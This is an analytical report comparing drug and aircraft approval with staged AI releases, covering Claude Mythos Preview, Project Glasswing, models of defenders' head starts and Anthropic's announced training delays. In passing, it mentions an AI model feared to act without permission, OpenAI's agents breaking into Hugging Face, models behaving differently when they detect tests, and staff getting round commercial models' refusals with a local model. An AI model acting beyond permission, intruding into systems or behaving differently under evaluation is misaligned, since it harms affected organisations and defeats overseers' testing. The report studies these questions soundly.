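The FDA accepts more uncertainty for some serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, it lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while further trials continue. Of 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 later needed a safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. This count includes less serious warnings, so it isn't directly comparable with the 32%. Eleven of the original approvals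 had been withdrawn, but only two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

A regulator that approves products earlier needs to find problems quickly afterwards. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand studies of drugs already on sale. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that an analysis of 560 drugs found no significant overall change in the time to the first safety action.

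### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline can make a regulator decide before it is ready. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had missed some too. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others.

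Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result considerably. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They proposed that it occurs because officials work out the label warnings and the plan for managing the drug's risks in the last weeks of a review, when the deadline may leave too little time for both.

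In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data set still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out other likely causes. With corrected data, they found no robust or statistically significant effect. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the result, but that does not make the corrections wrong.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, a later study by Downing's team with its own sample, found that drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others (95% confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews.

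These two findings are compatible if reviewers approve straightforward drugs quickly and need all the available time for difficult ones, which might have more problems even without a deadline. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have done at least as badly, and Carpenter's original study found that they did better. It therefore seems likely that the deadline causes some of the problems, but how many is uncertain. There is little sign that a short review is dangerous when reviewers have finished their work.

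### A different approval standard for each disease

FDA reviewers normally accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat argue that this standard should depend on the disease. If a disease kills most patients and has no treatment, rejecting a drug that works does far more harm than approving an ineffective one.

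Let *a* be the chance that an ineffective drug passes and *b* the chance that an effective one fails. For a trial of a given size, lowering *a* raises *b*. If half of all candidate drugs work, the expected cost per candidate is:

½ × *a* × (cost of approving an ineffective drug) + ½ × *b* × (cost of rejecting an effective drug)

The best standard is the value of *a* that minimizes this sum. Isakov and colleagues took the relative harms of the two errors from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease.

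The next table uses invented costs to show how the method works. At the usual 2.5% standard, the trial in the example would pass 80% of effective drugs.

| Relative cost of the two errors | Best standard (ineffective drugs that pass) | Effective drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval costs five times as much | 2.4% | 20.5% |
| Both errors cost the same | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong rejection costs five times as much | 20.5% | 2.4% |

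In this example, the usual standard is right only if a wrong approval does almost five times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That may be true for a new headache pill, but it is hard to believe for a drug that treats a disease that kills most patients within a year.

Isakov and colleagues calculated the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective treatment for 25 of the deadliest diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so by this measure the FDA is not strict enough for that disease.

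One objection to a lenient standard is that if a quarter of ineffective drugs could pass, companies would have a reason to test more of them, and the share of candidates that work would fall. Health insurers might also spend a lot on useless treatments, a cost that a measure of healthy life doesn't capture. Still, a regulator using this method has to state how much weight it gives each type of error, which a single threshold for all diseases doesn't require.

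### How an airliner gets its certificate

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design. In the United States, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two agree which safety rules apply and how to show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then supplies analyses and test results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA separately approves the factory and each finished aircraft. Certification usually takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five years for a modified version of an existing one. Much of this work overlaps with the aircraft's development, so certification delays release by less than the full period.

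Aviation rules allow a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate this by flying, because 90% confidence would take 2.3 billion hours without such a failure, by the same arithmetic that applies to missile tests. That is more than 260 years of non-stop flight by 1,000 aircraft.

Engineers therefore combine the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A design would meet the standard if both sensors had to fail to cause a disaster, but would miss it by a factor of 10,000 if one failure were enough. The accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the engineers judge what each failure would do to the aircraft and whether the failures are independent.

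The FAA does not have enough staff to check everything itself, so it lets selected employees of the manufacturer approve much of the design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider could, but they have a conflict of interest because their employer wants its certificate on time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 as a modified version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier versions, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down.

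MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, so it classed one as a "major" failure, which the rules allow about once in 100,000 hours. This classification made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor.

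The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after five years. It had delegated most of the detailed approvals to Boeing's own staff, and important FAA officials did not know how powerful the plane's MCAS flight-control software had become. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots would need. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

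On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly.

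A longer review would have prevented the crashes only if someone independent had used the time to examine the revised software. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about critical systems and gave the agency more control over the employees who approve designs on its behalf.

### Which comparisons with AI hold

Drug regulators and companies can usually agree on an endpoint, the result that decides whether a trial has succeeded, such as longer survival or lower blood pressure. Testers of AI models have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its users or how much it would help a terrorist. Isakov's method is of little use until somebody can estimate the harm from each error, and the same is true of economic models of how long to wait before releasing AI.

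Drugs and aircraft also change slowly. An approved pill contains the molecule tested in its trials, and a manufacturer needs new approval to change an aircraft significantly. AI companies replace their models so quickly that a ten-month review like the FDA's would last longer than most of a model's commercial life. A patent also protects a new drug from copies for years, while an AI company's lead over open models lasts only months.

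For these reasons, neither Peltzman's 5–10% nor aviation's one in a billion applies to AI, even if lawmakers follow the proposals to regulate models like aircraft. Rare harms are still hard to catch in testing, because a thousand test conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000, and a popular model may have millions of conversations a day. Developers can repeat automated tests far more cheaply than drug companies can recruit patients, but extra tests don't help if the model behaves differently when it detects them.

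The evidence on deadlines is relevant to the American government's 30 days of access to covered frontier models. Testers may finish testing most models early but need more than 30 days for the most worrying one. A fixed limit would then cut short the most important review, so an extension would be sensible when testers can name a specific unresolved danger.

The 737 MAX is probably the closest parallel, because Boeing made MCAS more powerful after its early safety analysis, and regulators relied on the company to tell them what had changed. Outside evaluators of AI models depend on developers in the same way. Evaluators need to know exactly how the released model differs from the one they tested, and they need the right to retest it if the difference could matter.

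## How to release in stages and decide how long to wait

A developer that gives some users access to a model before its public release has to decide who those users are, which safeguards apply to them, how long the stage lasts and what ends it.

### Who goes first, and with which safeguards

Who should get a model first depends on the danger. If the developer fears that criminals will use the model to break into computers, it makes sense to start with the people who repair software, because they can close security holes before criminals find them. If it fears that the model will act without permission, as OpenAI feared with GPT-6.1 Astra, a few testers who watch the model closely would be a better start than a hundred security teams.

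Early users often need weaker safeguards than the public. A bank's security team may have to write a working attack to find out whether a flaw matters, and a classifier that blocks criminals will probably block that team too. The developer therefore has to rely on checking who these users are, limiting by contract what they may do, and monitoring their use.

| Option | Who has the model | Main protection | Can the developer reverse it? |
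|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer's staff | Internal controls | Yes |
| Limited access | Chosen organisations | Vetting, contracts and monitoring | Yes, although users keep what they have learned |
| General release of a hosted model | Any customer | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring | Mostly, by switching it off |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Default safeguards, which skilled users can remove | No |

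### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days.

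The model had already found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic reported the first results on 22 May in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

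Repairs were much slower where volunteers had to make them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

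The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts flaws of every severity and gives an even lower share, 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports. Both figures probably understate the progress, because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, the maintainers clearly couldn't keep up, and finding flaws faster would only have lengthened their queue. For open-source software, how long the limited stage stayed useful depended mainly on how fast people could fix flaws.

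On 2 June, Anthropic added to Project Glasswing about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### The public version and the lead Anthropic gave up

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to offer the public other models of the same class once it had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. Seven days later it launched Fable 5, the public model with safeguards.

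Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had finished the safeguards that week or decided that somewhat weaker ones would do, because it had not named in advance a test they had to pass. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complains that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release, then "tacked some guardrails on" two months later and sold it to anyone who could pay. That criticism is hard to answer without such a test, although developing safeguards before a public release is a sensible use of a limited stage.

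Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. Amodei says Anthropic lost much of its lead because of the delay, but he counts the delay from February, which makes it about four months. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a four-month delay could use up the whole lead.

However, Anthropic kept using the model. The forum post *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export* cites informal estimates by employees that Mythos made their research about four times as fast, and an outside estimate of 1.55 times. Even at the lower figure, four months of research with the model would produce about as much as six months without it. Anthropic probably lost more in sales than in technical progress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei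 lists as responsible, including the Mythos delay, were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

Limited access began as a temporary stage, but it continued after the public launch and became a lasting division between users. In November, any customer could use Fable 5.2, but only organisations that had passed a check could use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company had also opened a verification programme with three levels of access. Any security team could apply, and Anthropic was moving the Glasswing partners into one of the levels.

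### Why a head start helps defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models early access as a game. The developer first decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. The two sides then race to attack or fix the same software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for people to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

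A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. In the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 0.31 chance of finding a flaw and a 0.26 chance of turning it into an exploit. For a single flaw, that takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks. The defender's steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks. The same calculation with the estimates for the older Opus 4.6 completes the comparison:

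| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

An exploit takes fewer steps than a patch, so when the attacker and defender have the same model, the attacker finishes first on average. The defender needs sole access to a better model to finish first.

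Landolt and colleagues then solve the full game, in which attackers can also study a published patch to work out the flaw it repairs. The defenders' welfare is negative because it mainly counts damage, and one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. Welfare is −13.22 if everyone gets Mythos Preview at once and −9.47 if attackers stay on Opus 4.6. Keeping attackers on Opus 4.6 therefore raises welfare by 3.75 units, which cuts losses by about 28%, and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26.

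Landolt and colleagues also assume that the developer loses 0.05 units for each week of waiting. At that rate, the best head start is 24 weeks, which keeps 3.48 units of the gain.

Several assumptions make these numbers unreliable as a timetable:

- Nobody measured the weekly chances of success. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated them from benchmark results and other reports.
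- The cost of waiting is not based on data. Landolt and colleagues chose it from a range in which some intermediate wait is best.
- The 24 weeks apply to a game with two flaws. With one flaw, the best head start is only 12 weeks, and real defenders face thousands.
- All defenders get the model at once, and no attacker gets it early through a leak or a rival's release.

The patching speed does come from industry data, which puts the average repair time at about 63 days. Landolt and colleagues also reran the game with many success rates, and some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs. This reasonably supports giving defenders early access, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have waited 24 weeks instead of nine.

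### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers depend on the developer for access. A state agency may steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital can't easily do any of these, so withholding the model could delay the hospital longer than the agency.

In Commey's model, *λ* is the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, so they need 1/*λ* years on average. The chosen defenders get their protection working at a rate of *μ*. If general release follows after *τ* years, the chance that the defenders finish before both the release and the attackers is:

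*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey's illustrative starting values are *μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. Nine weeks of early access, as with Mythos Preview, would then give defenders a 33% chance of finishing in time. That chance rises to 58% with 24 weeks and 70% with a year, but it never exceeds 72%, however long the wait. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers three months, a year of early access gives defenders only an 11% chance.

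The fact that some attackers can quickly get a substitute for a model is not enough reason to publish it, because opportunistic criminals, who use whatever is easily available, may have no substitute and may gain the most from publication. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with default safeguards was best in 44% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent controlled access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%.

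Those shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 8% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32% when he widened them. The open policies in his analysis also involve publishing weights, so a mistake would be harder to reverse than with a hosted model such as Fable 5.

The model is more useful as a list of what to measure. A developer that wants to justify a wait should estimate how soon each group of attackers could get an equivalent, how quickly the chosen defenders can install protection, and how many other defenders must wait.

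### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long withholding a model can work. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for January to September 2025. Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

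Counted from April, AISI's range implies that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. A 24-week head start would have lasted until 22 September, so an open model could have ended it early.

AISI's estimate covers only cyber ability, and its evidence from longer simulated attacks comes from a few test networks. Some attackers can't use an open model as soon as it appears. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, eleven days after announcing it, but recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. A state could afford those chips, but a lone criminal would probably have to wait for a smaller version or for a company to rent out access.

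Some open models are already much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. These estimates are based on the models' advertised prices and leave out an attacker's other costs.

### When to stop waiting

Each week of a head start prevents less harm than the one before, because defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first. The developer should release the model when another week of delay would prevent no more harm than it causes.

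In an invented example, waiting initially prevents 40 units of harm a week. This rate halves every three weeks as defenders install patches, so after *t* weeks it is 40 × 2^(−*t*/3). Waiting also deprives people of 10 units of benefit from the model each week.

| Weeks waited | Harm avoided per week at that point | Total harm avoided | Total cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
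| 3 | 20 | 87 | 30 | 57 |
| 4 | 16 | 104 | 40 | 64 |
| 6 | 10 | 130 | 60 | 70 |
| 9 | 5 | 151 | 90 | 61 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 162 | 120 | 42 |

The developer should stop waiting after six weeks, when the harm avoided has fallen to 10 units a week. By about week 17, the total losses from waiting would equal the total harm avoided, so waiting that long would be no better than releasing the model on the first day.

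If a rival releases an equivalent after four weeks, attackers can use that model instead, so further waiting prevents almost no attacks. The developer should release its own model at once. But if the rival's safeguards work, attackers don't yet have an equivalent, and waiting may still be worthwhile.

The best wait depends more on the speed of repair than on the initial danger. If the harm starts at 80 units a week instead of 40, the best wait rises from six weeks to nine. If the harm halves every six weeks instead of every three, the best wait doubles to 12 weeks. At Glasswing, maintainers had repaired only 14% of the reported serious flaws after more than six weeks, so the danger in open-source software had probably not yet halved.

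The developer can influence that speed by setting a deadline. Landolt and colleagues describe a model by the economist Ashish Arora and others of when to publish a newly found software flaw. In that model, it is best to give the software's maker a limited time before publication, because a deadline makes the maker write the patch sooner. The software industry commonly allows 90 days.

A developer may also wait to learn how dangerous its model is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault that would cause a net loss of 1,000 units after general release. Four weeks of limited access would result in a loss of 40 units and reveal the fault half the time, if it exists. The wait would prevent a loss of 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 units on average, so it is worthwhile. If testers find nothing, the chance of the fault falls to about 5.3%. Another four weeks would prevent an average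 loss of only about 26 units and result in a loss of another 40, so the developer should release the model.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, and the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology too quickly.

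These arguments depend on the developer learning something about general release from a limited stage. Glasswing's partners could show Anthropic how well the model found flaws, but security teams at Apple and Microsoft don't use a model the way criminals would. Anthropic had to learn how the public version might fail from separate attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

### Defenders left out, and access that leaks

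Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large organisations with their own security teams. A good argument for choosing them is that a repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. But it doesn't protect a hospital whose own old software has flaws that nobody else is looking for. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced defensive tools, but by June it had chosen about 200 partners.

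The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases risk concentrating power in a few companies and government agencies. It also warns that efforts to keep models from attackers could divert money and attention from repairing weak infrastructure. An open application process would reduce the first risk, but small organisations also need people who can install the repairs.

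Safeguards can stop defenders from using models they already have access to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. According to Commey, the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Commey suggests that developers approve emergency teams in advance and give them a closely monitored version of the model with fewer restrictions.

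Wider access also creates more opportunities for a leak. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on a news aggregator, links to a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview. That is thin evidence for this case, but in general, small risks add up across partners. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The developer can close a stolen account, but if the weights are stolen, the head start is permanently lost.

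Partners can also leak what the model has found, and a list of unpatched flaws is valuable even to an attacker who has never used the model. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic nevertheless relaxed its rules to let partners share findings outside the programme. Strict secrecy would have kept some companies from learning about flaws in their own software.

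### What should end a stage

A release stage without an end condition can last longer than the danger justifies. The chosen users may have an advantage over competitors and no reason to ask for wider access, while the developer can keep the model back for commercial reasons without saying so. Everyone else has to plan without a release date. In April, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release. The company later made release depend on safeguards but did not publish a standard for them.

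Commey proposes tying the end of a stage to results, such as tested patches, protection for the most important systems and help for organisations that cannot install the patches alone. Using results is better than setting only a date, which could arrive before anyone is safer. But if maintainers never catch up with the reports, a stage that depends only on results might never end.

A developer could combine a patching target with a deadline, for example by announcing that general release will follow once users have installed patches for 80% of the critical flaws found in the first two weeks, or after 12 weeks at the latest. A leak, a sharp fall in the cost of attacks or the release of an open equivalent would lead to an earlier review. The 12-week limit should apply only to patching, because a model with inadequate safeguards doesn't become safer when the deadline passes.

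## How to tell what is causing a delay

Companies, officials and critics often explain the same late release differently, and most of them have an interest in the answer. An outsider can check their explanations by asking four questions in order:

1. When did the technology first work for its developer? The end of training, the first use by staff or the first outside test can all give a date.
2. Which steps remained at that point? The list should include commercial ones, such as finding enough computers.
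3. Which step finished last, or held up the one that did?
4. When would the release have happened without that step? The difference between this date and the real one is the delay that the step caused.

The measured length of a delay can depend heavily on when it is taken to have begun. The Mythos delay, for example, lasted either four months or nine weeks, depending on the starting date. Anyone who quotes the length of a delay should therefore give the starting date too.

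In an invented example, a model works on 1 March and goes on sale on 12 May, 72 days later. Safety testing ends on 20 April, the company has enough computers on 5 May, and a government review ends on 10 May. All three run in parallel, and the company needs two days to launch once everything is ready.

| Step removed | Release date | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 May | 0 |
| Government review | 7 May | 5 |
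| Wait for computers | 12 May | 0 |
| Both | 22 April | 20 |

The review finished last, but removing it alone saves only five of the 72 days. Removing the computer shortage alone seems to save none. Removing both saves 20, because either one alone would still have caused most of that delay. When two steps finish close together, it is fairer to report their joint effect as well as their separate ones.

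Finishing dates can also mislead. If the engineers knew that the review would last until 10 May, they had no reason to pay extra for computers in April. Without the review, they might have hurried, and the release could have come well before 7 May.

The best way to tell how much a suspected cause delayed a release is to compare that release with a similar one the cause didn't affect. Apple Intelligence on the Mac, for example, reached Europe five months before the iPhone version. Without such a comparison, an outsider may only be able to estimate a range for the delay. The government's request to preview GPT-5.6 may have delayed its general release by up to 13 days, or not at all.

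### What each kind of document can prove

| Document | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report | The tests that the developer ran and their results | Whether the release waited for them |
| Official letter | What the government required, of whom and from what date | Why the government acted |
| Share prospectus | Events that could hurt investors | Exact dates, and how much each cause mattered |
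| Company post | The company's public explanation and promises | The original schedule |
| Leak | Facts that the company has not published | The whole story |

Companies usually publish a safety report when they release a model, after deciding that it is safe enough. If a company holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it may never publish a report on it. Someone who reads only these reports will therefore learn more about the checks that models passed than about the checks that stopped a release.

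An official letter can leave little doubt about why a company acted when it did. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department in June, and no commercial reason plausibly explains that timing. But the letter did not describe the danger, so it was poor evidence of whether the suspension was justified.

American law can make a company liable for a false statement of an important fact in its prospectus, even if nobody meant to deceive investors. A company is therefore unlikely to invent a delay there, but it has a reason to list every danger it can think of. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages to risk factors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, so a delay listed among them probably happened but may not have mattered much.

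Shareholders can sue over a misleading post by a listed company, but they generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A post is better evidence when the company admits something damaging to itself or makes a dated promise that outsiders can check later.

Leaked documents are easier to check than rumours. Freedom Bunker relays a claim by unnamed people that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are far more capable than their public ones and too dangerous to release. If this is true, the capabilities existed earlier than public dates suggest, but rumours of a powerful secret model can also make a company look good. Tech Trenches reports that after Anthropic's draft bill reached the press, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state laws. This more or less confirmed that the draft was genuine.

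### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Amodei used his second essay on pacing the frontier to announce several delays at once. They affect different stages of development, and different conditions end them:

| Measure | What it delays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training moved from November to January | Work on the next model | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
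| Hold on general release | The sale of new frontier models | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Limits on one model's internal use | Some work by Anthropic's staff | Further testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Research with that model | 14 days pass |

Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

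Some reporters confused the training delay with the hold on releases. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the release of its next model until January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model and that this gave researchers six more weeks. The article also quotes Amodei's description of the hold on general release, which has no six-week limit. An Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and a CNN story on Scripps News described the training delay correctly.

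A company that begins pre-training in January still has months of training and testing ahead. If these took six months in total, a customer who expected the model in January would have to wait until early July.

A six-week training delay doesn't necessarily delay the release by six weeks, because researchers may use the time to improve the training method, and something else could be holding up the release by the summer. The training delay also fails the procedure's first question, because the next model did not exist in November. Anthropic had postponed building a capability, whereas the hold on general release applied to models it had already built.

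Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November. If that hold covered every new frontier model, it must have started after that release, at most three weeks before Amodei announced it. If it covered only models stronger than Fable 5.2, it could have started earlier. Amodei's description, as Johnson quotes it, doesn't identify the models or give their original launch dates, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

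### One delay or two

Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft. The company had delayed the start of training, though NDTV reported that it had "paused" training, which suggests a run already under way, like the one OpenAI paused that summer.

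Tech Trenches treats the delay in the prospectus and the one in the essay as the same event. This is reasonable because "more than a month" is compatible with "at least six weeks". But Anthropic could have moved the run first to November and then to January, for a total delay of more than ten weeks. The reasons also differ slightly. In the essay, Amodei cited better alignment as well as protecting the weights, so the purpose of the delay may have widened.

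### The company's reading and the critics'

Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before it trained a more capable model. Amodei said no security or safety incident, and no credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. According to Mathur, the company had moved dozens of technical employees, many from the teams that train models, to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

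These measures make the company's account more believable, because moving skilled people away from building models slows their development, and hundreds of employees would know if it hadn't happened. But the measures don't show that the run could otherwise have started in November. If the model has to train on a restricted cluster and the cluster was late, the cause was both a security requirement and an ordinary construction delay. Anthropic may also have been waiting for the SpaceXAI computers due in December. No published evidence shows that it was, but the January date fits that explanation too.

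A critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule and rebranded the delay as "heroic moral restraint", while asking for a law that would make its competitors wait. Tech Trenches argues more carefully that outsiders can't check the dates, that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime.

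Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had chosen to delay the run. Presenting an accident as a choice would have been a legal risk, so the prospectus is evidence against the simplest version of the missed-schedule theory. But a company can still choose to delay a run that was already going to be late. The new products are weaker evidence against Anthropic than they seem, because it had trained them earlier, and a run that starts in January affects what it can sell months later.

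The share price doesn't settle the argument either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them whatever they thought of the essay. The rise therefore isn't clear evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little.

The 14-day wait may set Anthropic's research back by much less than 14 days. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster than the old one. Researchers who have to keep using the old model for 14 days lose 1.4 days' worth of work at the old speed. They would lose six to nine days if the wait were 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require. If research depended entirely on the new model, they would lose the whole period.

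Safety, security and alignment work is exempt from the wait once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt, and has not said that anyone will check which jobs used the model. Exempt work is also hard to separate from other research, because a better way to train a model to follow instructions could make it both safer and more useful.

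### How to make a delay verifiable

An outside evaluator could confirm much of this without publishing secrets. Before announcing a delay, the company would give the evaluator its planned dates and its conditions for going ahead. The evaluator would later compare these with the records of what the computers did, and publish only whether the company's account was accurate.

Anthropic already has outsiders who might confirm a start date. Johnson reports that it has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks AI companies have not fully kept their promise of such access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Freedom Bunker reports that after METR's review in the autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A start date is much less sensitive than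 a training method, so a company that refused to let an evaluator confirm one would deserve more suspicion.
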